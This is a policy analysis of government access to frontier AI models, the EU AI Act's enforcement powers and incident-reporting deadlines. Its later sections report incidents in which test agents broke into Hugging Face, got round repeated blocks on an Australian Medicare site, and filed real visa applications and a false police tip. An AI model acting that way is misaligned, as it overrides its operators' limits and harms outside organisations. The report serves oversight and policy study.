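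On September 10, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, three months after selected partners got the model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the Commission said the agency would not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The White House's reversal on British testers in October presumably made it easier for Anthropic to share later versions with the EU too.

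### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI responded very differently to a similar request. It agreed to limit GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to the partners' preview that began on June 26, the day Mythos 5 was partially released. OpenAI explains in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans beforehand. Its own tests had found that Sol did not reach the "critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework.

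The company said it didn't think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. It accepted the limit for the short term because it considered this the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The wider launch followed in July.

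It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls them government-approved. Quartz describes a "government-curated access list" and says this went beyond the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. It also reports that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A company left off the list can complain to OpenAI or buy from a competitor if OpenAI made the choice, but if officials made it, they are deciding which American businesses get a better product first.

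### Why the requests were hard to refuse

Export controls gave the government its most direct power over Anthropic. They took effect immediately, carried criminal penalties and did not require officials to prove anything in advance. The threat remained after the order ended, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

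Government contracts are another source of pressure, and Anthropic had recently lost many of its own. In a separate dispute over military use of Claude, the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic has challenged in court.

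By June, then, Anthropic had relatively little federal business left for the government to threaten. Other developers had more to lose, and they had seen what happened to Anthropic. There is no evidence that anyone mentioned contracts to OpenAI when asking it to limit its launch.

Public blame also hurt Anthropic. Sacks told his followers that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". The accusation was particularly awkward for a company that presents itself as unusually careful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to go public, so it badly needed investors to believe its products would stay on sale.

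The Commission had much less leverage. It could complain in public and point to the powers that the AI Office would gain in August to enforce the AI Act. Regnier said in May that once those powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Anthropic provided access about five weeks after they began, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" and did not say that it had used the powers. The approaching deadline may still have helped, as may the end of the American controls, which came in between.

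### Are these requests still voluntary?

Anthropic's dealings with the Commission were voluntary in the ordinary sense. The company refused or put off the Commission's requests for five months, and the consequence was mainly bad press. The directive of June 12, by contrast, was an order, and nobody involved describes it otherwise. It is less clear whether OpenAI's limited launch was voluntary, or the promises Anthropic made as its models came back.

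The administration can argue that both companies agreed voluntarily, since no statute required them to. Many voluntary arrangements are backed by a power to compel. Food companies, for example, often recall a product voluntarily when they know that a regulator could order it. An official also told Axios that the government was concerned only with models at or above the level of Mythos, which excludes most AI products. And according to Sacks, officials turned to compulsion only after Anthropic refused a request.

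The companies objected to officials making up the process as they went along, not to a government having some say. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block deployment of a dangerous model, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the letter, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases.

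They had a good case, because Anthropic had no published standard to meet, whereas a food company can look up what counts as contaminated and can challenge a recall. Anthropic says it let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, which is roughly what a cooperative company does under the voluntary approach. It still lost both models three days after releasing them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the unpredictability is bad for investors and does not improve security. Members of Congress from both parties were uneasy too. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the department was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked Kessler whether Congress should look at the agency's policies before funding more enforcement.

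Calling OpenAI's launch "voluntary" is therefore legally accurate but misleading about the choice the company faced. OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it would have done so two weeks after the government took a competitor's models off the market without explaining why, and while one of them was still offline. Anthropic had even less freedom, since it negotiated its commitments while its products were under the controls. Promises made under pressure can still be good, and early access for testers would probably be worth having anyway. But officials shouldn't take such promises as evidence that a voluntary system works, because they don't know what either company would have agreed to without the threat.

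### Access for foreign governments

For other countries, the order was a warning about dependence. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) writes that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) urged European states to make control of their digital dependencies a priority. In July, the Commission announced a plan for "structured access", which would help public authorities and private companies obtain advanced cyber models. At a hearing that IAPP covered the same month, members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee about Europe's reliance on such products.

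These reactions leave open whether a developer owes a foreign government the access it gives its own. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, thinks it does, and said in May that the EU must have Mythos "on equal terms". Her position is strongest for a product on sale in Europe. A dangerous weakness in Fable 5 would expose a hospital in Lyon as much as one in Ohio, and testers who answer to the American government have no particular duty to look for flaws that matter mainly in France.

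Mythos was different because Anthropic wasn't selling it to the European public. The EU mostly wanted it for defence, to find weaknesses in European systems before somebody else did, so it was asking for help more than for a chance to inspect a product. Anthropic's partners could provide some of that help without sharing the model, by quickly passing on the flaws they found in software that Europeans use. But no American partner is likely to examine the control system of a Belgian water company, so some European defenders would still need the model itself.

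Developers can fairly answer that they cannot serve every government equally. Each additional group of testers is another place a model without safeguards could leak from, and some governments would use the model to attack others. A company can reasonably ask a foreign institute to show that it is competent and secure. UK AISI had done that before Mythos existed, while ENISA was still negotiating the terms when the American order arrived. If a friendly government meets the same standard, refusing it simply because it is foreign is harder to defend.

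A developer that accepts this duty may still be unable to fulfil it, because its own government can forbid the transfer. If ENISA and Anthropic had agreed on all terms on June 1, the letter of June 12 would still have ended the agency's access.

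## What can the European Union demand by law?

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that refuse to give it access to a model. At the time, it was still waiting for access to Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said that "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

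The EU's power to make demands of AI companies comes from the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers must generally keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, test their models and protect them from theft. According to SAIG, a guide to these duties, they must also notify the AI Office within two weeks after a model reaches, or can reasonably be expected to reach, 10²⁵ training operations.

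### From a question to a fine

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if talks are not enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can ask for the documents a provider already has to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The provider "shall supply the information requested". Its lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for any errors in what they send.

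Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this to check whether a company is complying with the Act, but only if it has found the company's answers under Article 91 insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first requesting those answers, typically after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

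Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this step is harsher, the text requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate", not that an evaluation come first, though a court might well expect one. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

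The fines are in Article 101. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider, intentionally or through negligence:

- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- fails to answer a request for documents or information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested;
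- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. For companies with sales below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. In theory, a start-up could owe more than it earns in a year, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the safety rules, so a company cannot count on a smaller fine by keeping an unsafe model away from testers.

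Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. No such procedure preceded the American order against Anthropic in June.

### How deep the access can go

The Act mentions interfaces and source code but leaves the details to a later regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on July 20, 2026. The regulation goes further than anything the US government has publicly requested. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. The Commission's access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

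Several of the rules address problems that evaluators have had elsewhere. The Commission can set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the connection, and the provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. Officials could therefore demand that a provider fix a fault like the missing reasoning summaries in UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. They can also make the provider switch off any logging of their activity, which helps keep their test questions secret.

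The access must suit the evaluation's aims, so the Commission could not justify asking for weights if it could answer its question through the ordinary interface. The regulation leaves the deadline for providing access to each decision, and a provider that needs longer must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The regulation does not limit how long testing may take, whereas the American order allows up to 30 days.

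In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, for instance, and the company appears to have broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. Executive Order 14409 gives American officials no such power, although export controls had much the same effect on Fable 5.

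The Commission may find it hard to use all this access. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says the AI Office has around 125 staff, not all of whom work on frontier models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Officials who received a model's weights would also need a secure place to run them, and UK AISI's accident in July showed how easily an experienced team can get this wrong.

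Outside experts could ease some of the shortage, but the Commission has to consider whether they had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This counts against many of the people who know these models best.

An American company also remains bound by American law when the EU threatens to fine it. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 under Article 92 while the June export controls applied, Anthropic would have had to break either European or American law. Article 101 contains no exception for this situation. An EU official told AFP anonymously that Europe could again have difficulty getting access.

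### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states the duties of frontier developers in general terms. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes in more detail how a company can meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

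Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a report on each of its most capable models, describing the risks it found, how it tested for them and what safeguards it added. It should send the report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the European market, but can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report first. Officials can use a report that arrives on release day to decide whether to investigate, but it gives them no time to review the model before release.

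Signatories also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They should give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. Because OpenAI signed the Code, the AI Office could reasonably ask the company whether three days were adequate for Apollo Research to test GPT-6 Astra.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. Meta, which did not sign, has to show by other means that it meets them, and the Commission judges whether those means are good enough. This gives Meta more freedom but less certainty, because it cannot show that it followed an agreed text. In practice, the Code seems to be the standard for everyone. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects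 providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

The Commission can still investigate a company that has signed the Code, but signing may affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account. This could reduce the fine for a company that kept its commitments, and might increase it for one that signed and then ignored them.

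### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission began using its powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first letters to August 24. A law-firm note published by Mondaq gives the date as August 29, which is too late, because by August 26 a Commission spokesman had said that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

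The letters were confusingly titled "Simple request for information". For some purposes, EU law distinguishes between a simple request, which a company may ignore, and a request by formal decision, which it must answer. The Mondaq note explains that the AI Act makes this distinction for certain AI systems, meaning finished products built on a model. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, has only one kind of request, which the provider must answer.

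A company that ignores a request for information risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, and the request may not warn it of this. Article 91 requires the Commission to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not the fine for failing to reply, which appears only in Article 101. A small provider without a lawyer in Brussels could easily conclude that a "simple" request was optional, so the Commission would do well to rename it.

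In one of the two sets of letters, the Commission asked companies about safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by Euractiv, it asked how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give external evaluators, how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Companies could withhold this information under the voluntary system, but they must now answer the Commission truthfully or risk a fine.

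The other set concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. But in Borak's report, the spokesman's figure of more than 30 seems to cover both sets, so it is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Probably few did, because few companies make models of that kind.

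At the time, the Commission did not name the recipients or publish its deadlines. Virkkunen said the safety questions had gone to developers of the most advanced models, but not to all of them, because officials had been in close contact with some in recent months. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received letters, but none had replied by the time it published. Companies could apparently avoid a formal request by talking to the AI Office voluntarily, which gives others a good reason to do the same.

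### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's most serious questions so far concern incidents this summer in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials as saying that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. On July 31, the officials were still deciding whether to follow up formally.

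On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed the same day that the AI Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies.

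The Commission asked for more details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a French report, adds that officials wanted to know how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, and that the replies arrived on November 24. If that date is right and the Commission sent these requests in the first half of October, the companies took about six to eight weeks to answer.

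In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information, for which we are currently assessing the replies". So as of early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or demanded access to either company's models over the intrusions.

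Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, not that it had found a violation. If it then issued preliminary findings, each company would have at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. Lawyers and technical experts from outside the company could see nearly all the Commission's documents without redactions, under strict confidentiality. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

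Both companies disclosed the intrusions in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on August 2. The companies' duties were already in force, but they could argue that the Commission cannot punish them for what happened before that date. That defence wouldn't cover any failure that continued after August 2, or a misleading answer to the October letters.

Politics may also influence the decision. President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law last summer, he warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". But Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". If the Commission let its first serious case lapse, it would find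 it harder to get answers from the next company.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* contains the full definition. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not apply if an agent escapes from a test of an unreleased model.

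Some of the Act's supporters read it the same way. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, told AFP that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They consider this a serious gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

The Commission disagrees, but its representatives have described its position differently. An official quoted by Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, went a little further, telling AFP that the Act can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase" if the provider loses control of a model in a way that affects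 the EU's internal market.

The lawyers have the better argument on the definition alone. The exclusion ends when a company places its model on the market, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been offered to anyone. The definition does not mention a model's effects. If the Commission's reading depends on effects, it must also show effects in Europe, which is presumably why it asked both companies about European victims.

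Other parts of the Act help the Commission. A provider must notify it of a model with systemic risk while the model is still in development, which would make little sense if the law did not cover unreleased models at all. The Act also requires providers of such models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. The exclusion covers a model only before its release, so if one of the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe, the company could not rely on the exclusion, even though the intrusion happened during a test.

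Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory may avoid some of the difficulty, because the Commission would accuse the company of preparing its tests badly and would not have to treat the escape itself as a violation. But the Commission would still need to connect that failure to a model the Act covers.

Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and only if one of the companies challenges a Commission decision. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported in September that Google had disclosed a similar incident with a Gemini model, so the answer will matter to more than two companies.

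It matters even more for pre-release access. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot use Article 92 to demand a model not yet released in Europe. A limited release is a harder case, since supplying a model to a few European partners might already count as placing it on the market. But even on the Commission's own reading, the Act applies to an unreleased model only after it has escaped and done something that affects Europe. Until then, European officials who want to test the model have to ask its developer for access.

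## How soon must a company tell a government about a serious incident?

Officials can't investigate an escaped agent until they know about it, and sometimes only the developer can tell them. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and nobody in the government noticed. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the event.

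### The Medicare breach

The website belongs to an agency, Services Australia, and publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicine, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on November 23. It reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. On the Medicare site, the agent got round repeated blocks and saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

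OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12 and may have discovered it earlier. Four weeks later, the team emailed an address that the public can use to report security flaws.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government, by email, was "unacceptable". He evidently expected the company to contact the government directly, and much sooner. It had an opportunity that month, when Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

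OpenAI first said the delay was due to "validating and investigating the facts". On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

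The government was slow too. Services Australia read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and didn't confirm the flaw until September 15. It then told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office was told on September 19. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, and it attracts hoaxes. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that the agency could manage it better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had missed the breach, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

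The government was responsible for those nine days, although a phone call to the Signals Directorate would probably have avoided most of that delay. OpenAI's four weeks did more damage, because during that time anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it, and the people able to fix it didn't know it existed.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and gives them regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025, and by the hearing it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

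### Hugging Face, Anthropic and the order of notice

OpenAI was reviewing those old runs because its agents had broken into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out only four days later, on July 20, that its agents had probably carried it out.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The European Commission had learned of both companies' incidents before the public did, but Australia did not learn of a breach of its own site until September.

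Anthropic reported another incident in October. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. According to TVN24's Polish report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, Anthropic detected the problem in late September and told the department on October 8. The department processed none of the applications.

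Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police followed a similar timetable. An agent submitted the tip on July 18, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of the incident in early October. They had already classed the tip as spam but still criticised the delay. According to *白宫指Anthropic模型到政府网站耍诈 强制AI业者通报补救安全事故*, a report by Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, Anthropic said incidents of this kind had minimal effects in the real world. That seems fair for a discarded tip, but Anthropic could not have known how the police had treated it until it asked them.

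The delays had different causes. OpenAI took at most 55 days to notice the Medicare breach and then at least 29 more to report it. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the false tip but only a week or two to tell the police. A strict reporting deadline would have helped Australia much more than Philadelphia, where the main problem was that Anthropic had not watched its agent closely enough.

### The deadlines in law

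Two American states and the EU set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents. The rules differ in how long developers have, what event starts that period, and what counts as an incident.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or law enforcement in the 24-hour cases |
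| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or determines that it occurred | The state |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The Act does not specify | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | The same as under the Act |

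Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a company has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. A bill analysis from the California Legislature instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself, which would have made a report on the Medicare breach due on July 3, before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. The statute overrides the analysis, so the 15 days start at discovery.

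The start of New York's 72-hour deadline is open to a similar dispute. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The bill legislators passed that June also started the 72 hours when a developer had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. A company that is still checking its logs may have a reasonable belief weeks before it says it has determined anything. Under the Code of Practice, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so signatories cannot wait until they are certain.

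None of these rules governed the Medicare case. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the European rules protect the EU. SB 53 has applied to OpenAI since January 2026, but it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers loss of control or theft of a model if somebody is injured or killed, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. California sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads file names on a statistics site falls far short of that. Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to notify Californian officials, not Australian ones.

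The Medicare dates still show how strict each deadline is. The next table counts three of the deadlines from different starting dates and treats the September 10 email as the report. The five-day column assumes that the breach would count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. OpenAI could dispute that, since Australian officials rated the breach's impact as low.

| Clock starts | Time until notice | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
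|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1 | 40 days | 37 days late | 35 days late | 25 days late |
| August 12 | 29 days | 26 days late | 24 days late | 14 days late |
| August 26 | 15 days | 12 days late | 10 days late | On time |

August 12 is the latest plausible date for the discovery, because the incident was already on file by then. Counting from that date, OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines, and it would have missed them by more if it discovered the incident earlier. The last row shows how the answer could change if the law let a company count from when it finished checking the facts. If OpenAI had finished checking on August 26, its email would have met the 15-day deadline on the last day, although the Australians would have been told no sooner.

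The AI Act's wording is harder to apply, because a company could argue that four weeks of investigation was not an "undue" delay. Kwon's admission that OpenAI should have told those affected "much sooner" would weaken that argument.

If the reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, the developer also has a reason not to search thoroughly. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched billions of old runs. A company that didn't search might never discover such a breach, so its deadline would never start. Reporting rules therefore depend on a separate duty to monitor.

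### What Washington demanded in October

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's secret framework for frontier models had no process for companies to publicly report real incidents caused by their unreleased models.

A month later, the administration appeared to impose a duty to report. On October 9, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's visa applications by declaring that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The task force, which President Trump had announced five days earlier, called this a critical national security responsibility that was not optional, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. It also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. Lianhe Zaobao described the requirement as compulsory in its headline.

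But the statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement, as Axios pointed out in a report relayed by TVN24. Eight days later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as something it was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due by February 1, 2027, 120 days after October 4. On responsibility, Clayton said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." For now, the requirement is best understood as a demand from a government that can put pressure on companies in other ways.

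The task force also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a way for companies to report breaches and other incidents. On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published voluntary practices on some of the same issues. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving does not count, because somebody did instruct it. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. Near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents, are a separate category.

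This definition is much broader than California's. The visa applications probably meet it, and so does the Medicare breach, since OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend. Under the practices, companies should notify the organisations whose systems an agent compromised, meet their legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily share further details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. If so, they could matter in court even though companies don't have to follow them.

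The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a more forceful approach, sending civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC wanted records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also intends to question senior executives under oath, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports. The FTC plans to send demands to other organisations as well.

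A civil investigative demand is a kind of subpoena that the FTC can issue without first asking a judge. It can require a company to hand over documents, answer questions in writing and provide witnesses. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and defying the court's order can put the company in contempt. Testimony under such a demand goes to the FTC's own investigators, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress.

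The demands let the FTC compare what the companies knew, and when, with what they told their customers. The EU's AI Office used formal requests for a similar purpose that autumn. The FTC's demands are not an accusation, and they do not create a duty to report future incidents.

### Early notice or verified notice?

OpenAI's original reason for waiting had some merit. An early report may be wrong about what the agent did or which systems it reached, so the recipient may take a service offline unnecessarily. An agency that receives too many false alarms will start to ignore them. A detailed warning can also help attackers if it leaks before the flaw is fixed.

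Companies also have legal worries. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Investigators need this information to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it as evidence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, so he belongs to a body that wants companies to report quickly and runs an agency that may sue them over what they report. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep some of the material confidential. This is sensible advice for a company, but it won't make its reports faster or more candid.

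The case for early notice is that the victim can act on very little information. Services Australia could take the site offline once it knew which site had a flaw and roughly when the agent had used it, even without knowing why the agent had misbehaved. The victim may also hold evidence the developer lacks, such as server logs, and may delete them after a few weeks unless told to keep them. In the Medicare case, government staff had to search their logs in September for traces of a visit in June.

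Reports of confirmed intrusions are also less likely to overwhelm governments than it might seem. The 100 or so organisations that OpenAI has notified are spread around the world, so no single government has had an unmanageable number. Near-misses could be far more numerous, so it makes more sense to report them in batches.

Waiting does not reliably produce better reports, either. Manifold collected 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells AI security, and the 70 days include the time before companies knew anything was wrong. Some companies may also have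 told the victims privately much sooner. Still, the figures offer little evidence that companies use the extra time to give the public a full account.

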